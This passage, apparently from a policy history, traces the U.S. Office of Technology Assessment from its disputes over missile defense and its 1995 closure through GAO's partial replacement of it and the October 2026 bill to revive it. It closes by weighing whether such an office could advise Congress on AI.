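The Defense Department still blocked the last three chapters, which covered Soviet countermeasures and the system's ability to survive an attack. OTA published their tables of contents and summarized their main conclusions in the first chapter. The public could read OTA's judgment that Soviet antisatellite weapons might severely weaken the system, but not the analysis behind it. OTA protested that withholding the analysis "stifles rational public debate."

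OTA had a legal right to demand information from agencies, but that right did not extend to publishing it. A new office that studies secret programs should set a time limit for security reviews in advance and decide who outside the agency under study will resolve disputes.

### Checking Soviet nuclear tests

OTA had better data on nuclear testing than on missile defense, because seismologists could check their methods against American explosions of known size, while no one could check a simulated battle against a real one. The Reagan administration had said the Soviet Union had probably broken a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. In *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, also published in May 1988, OTA concluded that the seismic evidence was consistent with Soviet compliance.

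The study gave senators an independent assessment of the evidence before they approved the treaty in 1990. The new inspection rules that the two governments had negotiated in the meantime probably mattered more to the vote.

### The charge of political bias

Complaints that OTA favored Democrats predated SDI. Representative Marjorie Holt, a Maryland Republican, resigned from its board in 1977, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy dominated the office. In *Fat City* (1980), the journalist Donald Lambro wrote that OTA's studies were "right in line with Kennedy's views," as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. Critics on the left, meanwhile, called OTA a rubber stamp for the White House.

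Carter's paper gave conservatives a more specific complaint. In November 1984 the Heritage Foundation published *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, in which Michael Warner, a consultant, accused OTA staff of trying to discredit SDI and of revealing secrets in the process.

His criticism of OTA's procedures was partly justified. The board had to approve full assessments but not background papers, and Carter's paper cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 that the director could spend without its approval. Gibbons then read long passages from the paper to a Senate committee and appeared to agree with them, so politicians and journalists understandably took one contractor's work for OTA's official view.

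OTA had also been careless about security. An Army official who saw a draft warned Carter and his program manager, Peter Sharfman, that it contained sensitive material belonging to the Energy Department and the SDI office. According to Warner, they got clearance from neither. Senator Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican on OTA's board, asked the Senate Ethics Committee to investigate, and the committee was still considering his request when Warner wrote. Carter maintained that the paper needed only well-known physics. The Pentagon reportedly would not identify the sensitive passages in public, so outsiders could not judge how serious any disclosure was.

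The Defense Department also asked OTA to withdraw the paper because of "numerous errors." Critics at Los Alamos and in the SDI program had written detailed rebuttals, which Warner cited without specifying the errors. Gibbons sent the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms to three reviewers: Charles Townes, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist; Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general; and William Perry, a former under secretary of defense. All three praised the paper and advised him not to withdraw it.

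Warner dismissed them as opponents of missile defense, though he gave evidence only for Townes. He missed a better objection to Kent, whom Carter had thanked in the paper for helping with the research. The judgment of three experts with that much experience still has some value, but Gibbons would have had a stronger defense if he had picked people with no connection to the paper and included a known supporter of SDI.

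Warner also pointed out that Thomas Karas, who managed OTA's next missile defense study, had written a book concluding that space lasers would not protect the country from nuclear war. Warner counted about four critics of SDI for every sympathizer on the study's panel. These were reasons to check the work closely, but not evidence that it was wrong. The panel did include Frederick Seitz, a physicist who had signed a letter attacking Carter's paper, as well as executives from Lockheed, Rockwell and Martin Marietta.

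Some of Warner's remedies were sensible. He wanted OTA to print the responses of the agencies it wrote about, as GAO did, and the 1988 report partly did this by including SDIO's replies in its main findings. But he also wanted to let advisory panels veto all or part of a report, which would have allowed people with a stake in a program to suppress criticism of it.

The argument continued after the 1988 report. That year Senator Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, called OTA's work on SDI "both pernicious and distorted." In 2016 Rush Holt, a physicist and former Democratic congressman, defended it, saying OTA saw that missile defense "wouldn't work as claimed, so they said so."

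Both men made OTA sound more hostile to SDI than it was. In the 1988 report, the agency praised the program's "impressive technical achievements" and accepted that a first phase might be possible. The options it gave Congress ranged from deploying whatever was available as soon as possible to returning to a smaller research program.

People could use evidence to argue about the technical objections, which concerned decoys, satellite defenses and decentralized software. Technical review was unlikely to settle the political complaints about Kennedy's influence and the staff's opinions, and these complaints were still damaging OTA's reputation among Republicans when the party won control of Congress in the 1994 elections.

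## Closing the office, replacing it and planning a new one for AI

Republicans took control of both chambers of Congress in January 1995 after promising to shrink the government, and they started with Congress's own budget. Their first spending bill for the legislative branch cut House committee staff by a third and GAO's budget by 15 percent, closed a warehouse and a parking lot, and eliminated funding for OTA, whose $22 million budget was about 1 percent of what Congress spent on itself.

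Ron Packard, a California Republican who chaired the subcommittee on legislative branch spending, managed the bill in the House. He told members on June 21 that anyone serious about the deficit had to start "with Congress itself" (Congressional Record, 1995). The Senate Republican caucus had already endorsed closing OTA, and its secretary, Connie Mack of Florida, chaired the Senate subcommittee that would write the bill.

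### Three votes in the House, one in the Senate

Representative Vic Fazio, a California Democrat, proposed giving OTA $18.6 million and keeping it as a separate agency. Amo Houghton, the New York Republican who chaired OTA's board, offered a compromise in which CRS would take over OTA's work with $15 million and about 140 of OTA's 190 staff. The money would come from the Library of Congress, of which CRS is a part. Packard said the library would lose 306 employees and a quarter of its cataloging as a result. Fazio replied that the House still had $26 million it was allowed to spend and could repay the library later.

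The American Institute of Physics report *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995) says that the House then voted 228 to 201 to replace Fazio's text with Houghton's, but rejected the resulting text by 214 to 213. Democrats accused the Republican leadership of closing the second vote while two Democrats were trying to vote. After an uproar, the leaders agreed to cancel that vote and hold it again.

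On June 22 the House approved Houghton's amendment by 220 to 204, as the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995) shows. The Congressional Research Service's history of OTA wrongly states that the amendment "was not passed," although it also quotes a Senate committee report according to which the House adopted it. The amendment never became law, which may explain the mistake.

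The Senate Appropriations Committee dropped OTA in July. Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, then proposed on the Senate floor to keep OTA open with $15 million taken from GAO and other congressional accounts. The Senate rejected this 54 to 45, according to AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995).

One of Hollings's cosponsors was Orrin Hatch, who had asked for the ethics investigation over Carter's missile defense paper. Hatch and several other Republicans who defended OTA had served on its board. People who had worked with the office seem to have valued it even when they quarreled with it, but most members of Congress had never served on the board.

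Sternberg reported in *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters* that negotiators from the two chambers settled the matter on July 27, providing $3.6 million to shut OTA down. They also took back the $15 million that the House had voted to give CRS and cut GAO's budget further, so Congress gave other agencies no money for the OTA work it had told them to absorb.

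### Whether OTA duplicated other agencies

Packard's main argument was that OTA duplicated the work of other bodies. He said that CRS had a science division, GAO had some scientific staff, and Congress could also turn to the National Academy of Sciences or hire contractors. He conceded that OTA had "done a good job" but thought its professionals could do the same work elsewhere.

Senator Daniel Inouye, a Hawaii Democrat, answered that GAO employed "auditors and accountants, not scientists," and that CRS was busy with members' requests. He also expected these agencies to lose money or take on new duties, and he was right about GAO. By Mack's figures, the bill would reduce GAO's staff to 3,865, from 5,150 in 1993.

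The Senate Appropriations Committee, which wanted OTA closed, also undermined Packard's case. In its report, the committee described the purposes, methods and governance of OTA and CRS as "quite different" and warned that merging them would substantially harm CRS. If the committee was right, CRS could not simply take over OTA's work as Packard had proposed. The committee cited these differences as a reason to reject Houghton's compromise but did not explain who would do OTA's work instead.

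Mack's better example of overlap was an OTA report on estimates of national health spending, a subject that he thought had little to do with technology and that other experts could have covered. OTA had broadened its range over the years, partly because committees kept asking it to, and so it more often studied subjects that other agencies also studied.

OTA and the other congressional agencies studied some of the same subjects, but mostly with different methods. OTA was the only one that regularly spent a year or more on a technical question, with a panel of opposing experts and oversight by a board split equally between the parties. Congress could reasonably have decided to do without such studies, but Packard told members they would still get them.

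Packard and Mack also complained that OTA had never studied the superconducting super collider, a particle accelerator in Texas that Congress canceled in 1993 after spending about $2 billion. Packard said OTA had refused. Hollings replied, in the Congressional Record (1995), that OTA needed a request before it could do a study and that the committee chairmen, who favored the project, "did not want that study."

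His answer was incomplete, because OTA's board and director could also start studies. But a director who used that authority against powerful chairmen would have risked the office's support. An office that depends on requests is likely to miss some of the projects that most need an outside opinion.

### Whether the reports came too late

Robert Walker, a Pennsylvania Republican who chaired the House Science Committee in 1995 and voted against Houghton's amendment, said in 2001 that OTA's reports too often "came well after the decisions had been made." He allowed that a late report might have intellectual value, but said Congress was paying for help with its own work.

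OTA's supporters pointed out that it also gave briefings, testified at hearings and published shorter papers. Representative Michael Oxley, an Ohio Republican on OTA's board, gave an example in the House debate. In September 1994 he had asked the office what it would cost telephone companies to make their new digital networks open to legal wiretaps. The FBI and the companies disagreed widely about the cost. By June 1995 he had preliminary results, and he expected the final report in July.

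Ten months was quick for OTA, but Congress had passed the wiretapping law in October, a month after Oxley asked for the study. The study could help the government carry out the law, but it came too late to help members decide whether to pass it. Although Oxley meant the example as praise for OTA, it partly supports Walker's argument.

Walker's criticism seems fair for the full assessments. A study that took 18 months used up most of a two-year Congress, and the committee chair who had asked for it might be gone by the time it appeared. The shorter products did remedy this, but they depended on the full assessments. Oxley found that OTA could start on his question quickly because it had already published several studies of telecommunications and still employed people who knew the field.

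Both complaints predated 1995. Senator Jim Sasser, a Tennessee Democrat, had told OTA in 1979 that colleagues kept asking him whether it duplicated other agencies' work and whether its studies ended up "in the warehouse gathering dust." Congress kept funding it for another 16 years. But by 1995 the new majority wanted visible cuts to Congress's own spending, and OTA was small enough to close in a single bill. Years of complaints about bias had probably also left it with fewer Republican supporters.

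### GAO takes over part of the work

After OTA closed, Congress asked the National Academies for more studies, but the increase did not last. GAO became the main substitute several years later. In 2001 Congress told it to spend up to $500,000 on a trial technology assessment and report by June 2002. Three senators asked for a study of border control, and GAO chose to look at biometrics, which identify people by features such as fingerprints. It consulted 35 outside experts at two meetings that the National Academies organized, and published the report in November 2002.

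The trial showed that GAO could produce a technical study in about a year, but it did not lead to many more. According to the Congressional Research Service, GAO produced 16 technology assessments from 2002 to 2019, fewer than one a year. OTA had produced 20 to 30 a year.

In 2019 GAO opened a larger team called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics and announced plans to expand it from 49 analysts to 140, close to the limit of 143 that Congress had once set for OTA's staff. The team has since studied AI repeatedly. Its April 2025 assessment of the environmental and human effects of generative AI, which produces text and images, compared policy options, as OTA reports did.

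Unlike OTA, GAO has no board of members of Congress overseeing its technology studies, and its head, the comptroller general, serves a 15-year term. This probably protects it from the quarrels over patronage and party influence that hurt OTA, but it also gives members less reason to feel that the reports are theirs. Congress built up this work through instructions attached to spending bills, and as of 2020 it had not written technology assessment into GAO's legal duties, so a later Congress could let the work shrink without repealing any law.

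Several European parliaments set up offices influenced by OTA, including France's in 1983, Britain's in 1989 and Germany's in 1990. All three outlived it.

### Attempts to restart OTA

In 2001 Representative Rush Holt, the New Jersey physicist who later defended OTA's missile defense work, introduced a bill to bring the office back, but it did not pass. That July the House debated human cloning, and Peter Deutsch, a Florida Democrat, said that in his nine years there members had never been so poorly informed on any issue. Ted Agres of *The Scientist* reported that Holt saw the debate as proof that Congress needed better technical advice.

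The most successful attempt to revive the office came in 2019, when Democrats controlled the House and proposed giving OTA $6 million (Cahlink 2019, *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed*). The House passed the proposal as part of a spending bill, but the final law did not include the money.

The $6 million would have paid for about 35 people at OTA's cost per job. OTA's last full budget was worth $33.4 million in 2019 dollars and supported about 190 jobs.

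Congress had meanwhile sought advice from the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that studies how government is run. The academy recommended strengthening GAO and CRS and adding a congressional science and technology adviser, with a council to coordinate the agencies. It did not evaluate whether to revive OTA, because Congress had been building up GAO since 2002, but its report is sometimes taken as a judgment against revival.

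Supporters also tried to change the 1972 law itself. Their bills would have renamed OTA the Congressional Office of Technology and told it to work faster, but support shrank each time:

- In 2019 the bill had 51 Democratic sponsors and one Republican, according to LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2019), a page on a site that tracks legislation.
- In 2022 it had 32 sponsors, all Democrats, as LegiScan's page on that year's bill shows.
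- In 2023 it had 11, again all Democrats, on LegiScan's list for the 2023 version.

None got out of committee.

### The bill of October 2026

Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced a new version, H.R. 10946, on October 29, 2026. Unlike the previous two bills, it has a Republican among its leading sponsors, Jay Obernolte of California, who co-chaired the House's task force on AI in 2024. However, one Republican is still far less than the support in both parties that OTA needed to survive.

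Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, described its main terms. They compare with the 1972 act as follows:

| | 1972 act | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | No deadline | Answers to questions within two weeks |
| Outside experts | Contractors, task forces and staff lent by federal agencies | May include scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies or research groups, for up to a year |
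| GAO and CRS | Could supply services to OTA | Must coordinate with the new office to avoid duplicate work |
| Money | Up to $5 million for the first two fiscal years, then whatever was necessary | No sum specified |

The bill responds directly to the 1995 complaints that OTA was slow and duplicated other agencies' work by setting a two-week deadline and a duty to coordinate. OTA's staff had met regularly with their counterparts at the other agencies, and critics still accused it of duplication, so a legal duty to coordinate may not change many minds.

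Earlier drafts dealt with other weaknesses in the 1972 act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023) would have let any member of Congress request an assessment, giving the minority party a direct way to ask for studies. The office would have tried to do equal numbers for each party. Party leaders in each chamber would have jointly chosen that chamber's board members. The board would also have reported each year how many requests the office received and what it did with them, giving the office better evidence of its usefulness.

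Will reported on the new bill on November 2, about two months before this Congress ends in early January 2027. If both chambers have not passed the bill by then, it lapses and its sponsors have to start again.

### Whether a new office could help with AI

The sponsors argue that Congress must make decisions about AI, biotechnology and fusion energy without anyone of its own to explain these technologies. In *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Don Beyer, Takano said that Congress "cannot continue flying blind into the future." The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group that supports the bill, argued in *I Want My OTA* (2026) that members should not have to rely solely on the people selling a technology to learn its risks and benefits.

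Senator Bartlett made the same complaint in 1963 about federal agencies rather than companies. It is probably stronger now. In 1985 OTA could ask university researchers whether the Pentagon's plans for AI were realistic, because universities were doing much of the leading work. Today the companies that build the most advanced systems know far more about them than anyone outside, and they have much to gain or lose from what Congress decides.

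A good office would still be of little use if members ignored it. The federation's *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its title, and predicts that members will bring their questions early if the office does its job well. OTA's history is less encouraging. Committee chairs requested many studies, but critics said the agency served a very narrow group, and it didn't get enough votes when it needed them.

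Opening the office to every member, as the 2023 draft proposed, would widen that group but could overload the staff. If each of the 535 voting members sent one question every three months, a staff of 35 would receive more than 2,100 a year, or about 60 each. Congress limited who could make requests to OTA partly to avoid this problem.

Two weeks is also too short for the panel meetings and outside reviews that made OTA's reports hard to dismiss. In that time a specialist can summarize what is already known and perhaps call a few colleagues. That helps a committee about to vote on an amendment. But on a disputed question, such as whether a new AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, the office would risk putting its name on a wrong answer.

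The 2023 draft sensibly separated quick answers from assessments. Staff could brief members without the board's review if they relied on existing research and their own expertise. A new office would need to keep this separation and reserve enough time for longer studies, or its staff would soon have little research of their own to draw on.

Experts on leave from their jobs would help the office keep up with AI, which changes so fast that permanent staff can fall behind. But a visitor limited to one year might not finish a full assessment. Someone on leave from an AI company would also expect to return to it, so the office could use such people as advisers or reviewers and not let them work on conclusions that affect their employers.

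The hardest objection for the sponsors to answer is that GAO already does much of this work. It has a technology team, a reputation with both parties and the administrative staff that a new agency would have to hire. If Congress mainly wants more long reports on AI, giving GAO another $6 million would probably produce them sooner. If it mainly wants quick answers for individual members, CRS exists for that. The case for a separate office depends on having the same people do both, so that those answering a member's urgent question have already spent a year studying the subject, and on having a bipartisan board of members to defend their work. OTA came fairly close to this at its best, but a staff of 35 could manage it for only a few subjects at a time.

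Any of these agencies would have trouble getting information that AI companies do not disclose. GAO's 2025 assessment found that companies generally did not report details of their generative AI systems' energy and water use. Information about dangerous capabilities, security failures and unreleased models is even more sensitive.

Federal agencies must give OTA information, but companies have no such duty, so the office would usually have to rely on their voluntary cooperation. The board could presumably subpoena a company, but only with votes from both parties, and the company could still challenge the subpoena in court.

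Companies might agree more readily if they trusted the office with their secrets. The act already lets the board withhold trade secrets when it publishes a report, so the office could study confidential data and release only its findings. But the dispute over the missile defense chapters showed that the owner of the secrets may object to the findings too. An office that relies on a company's goodwill for its data would find it harder to publish findings the company opposes.
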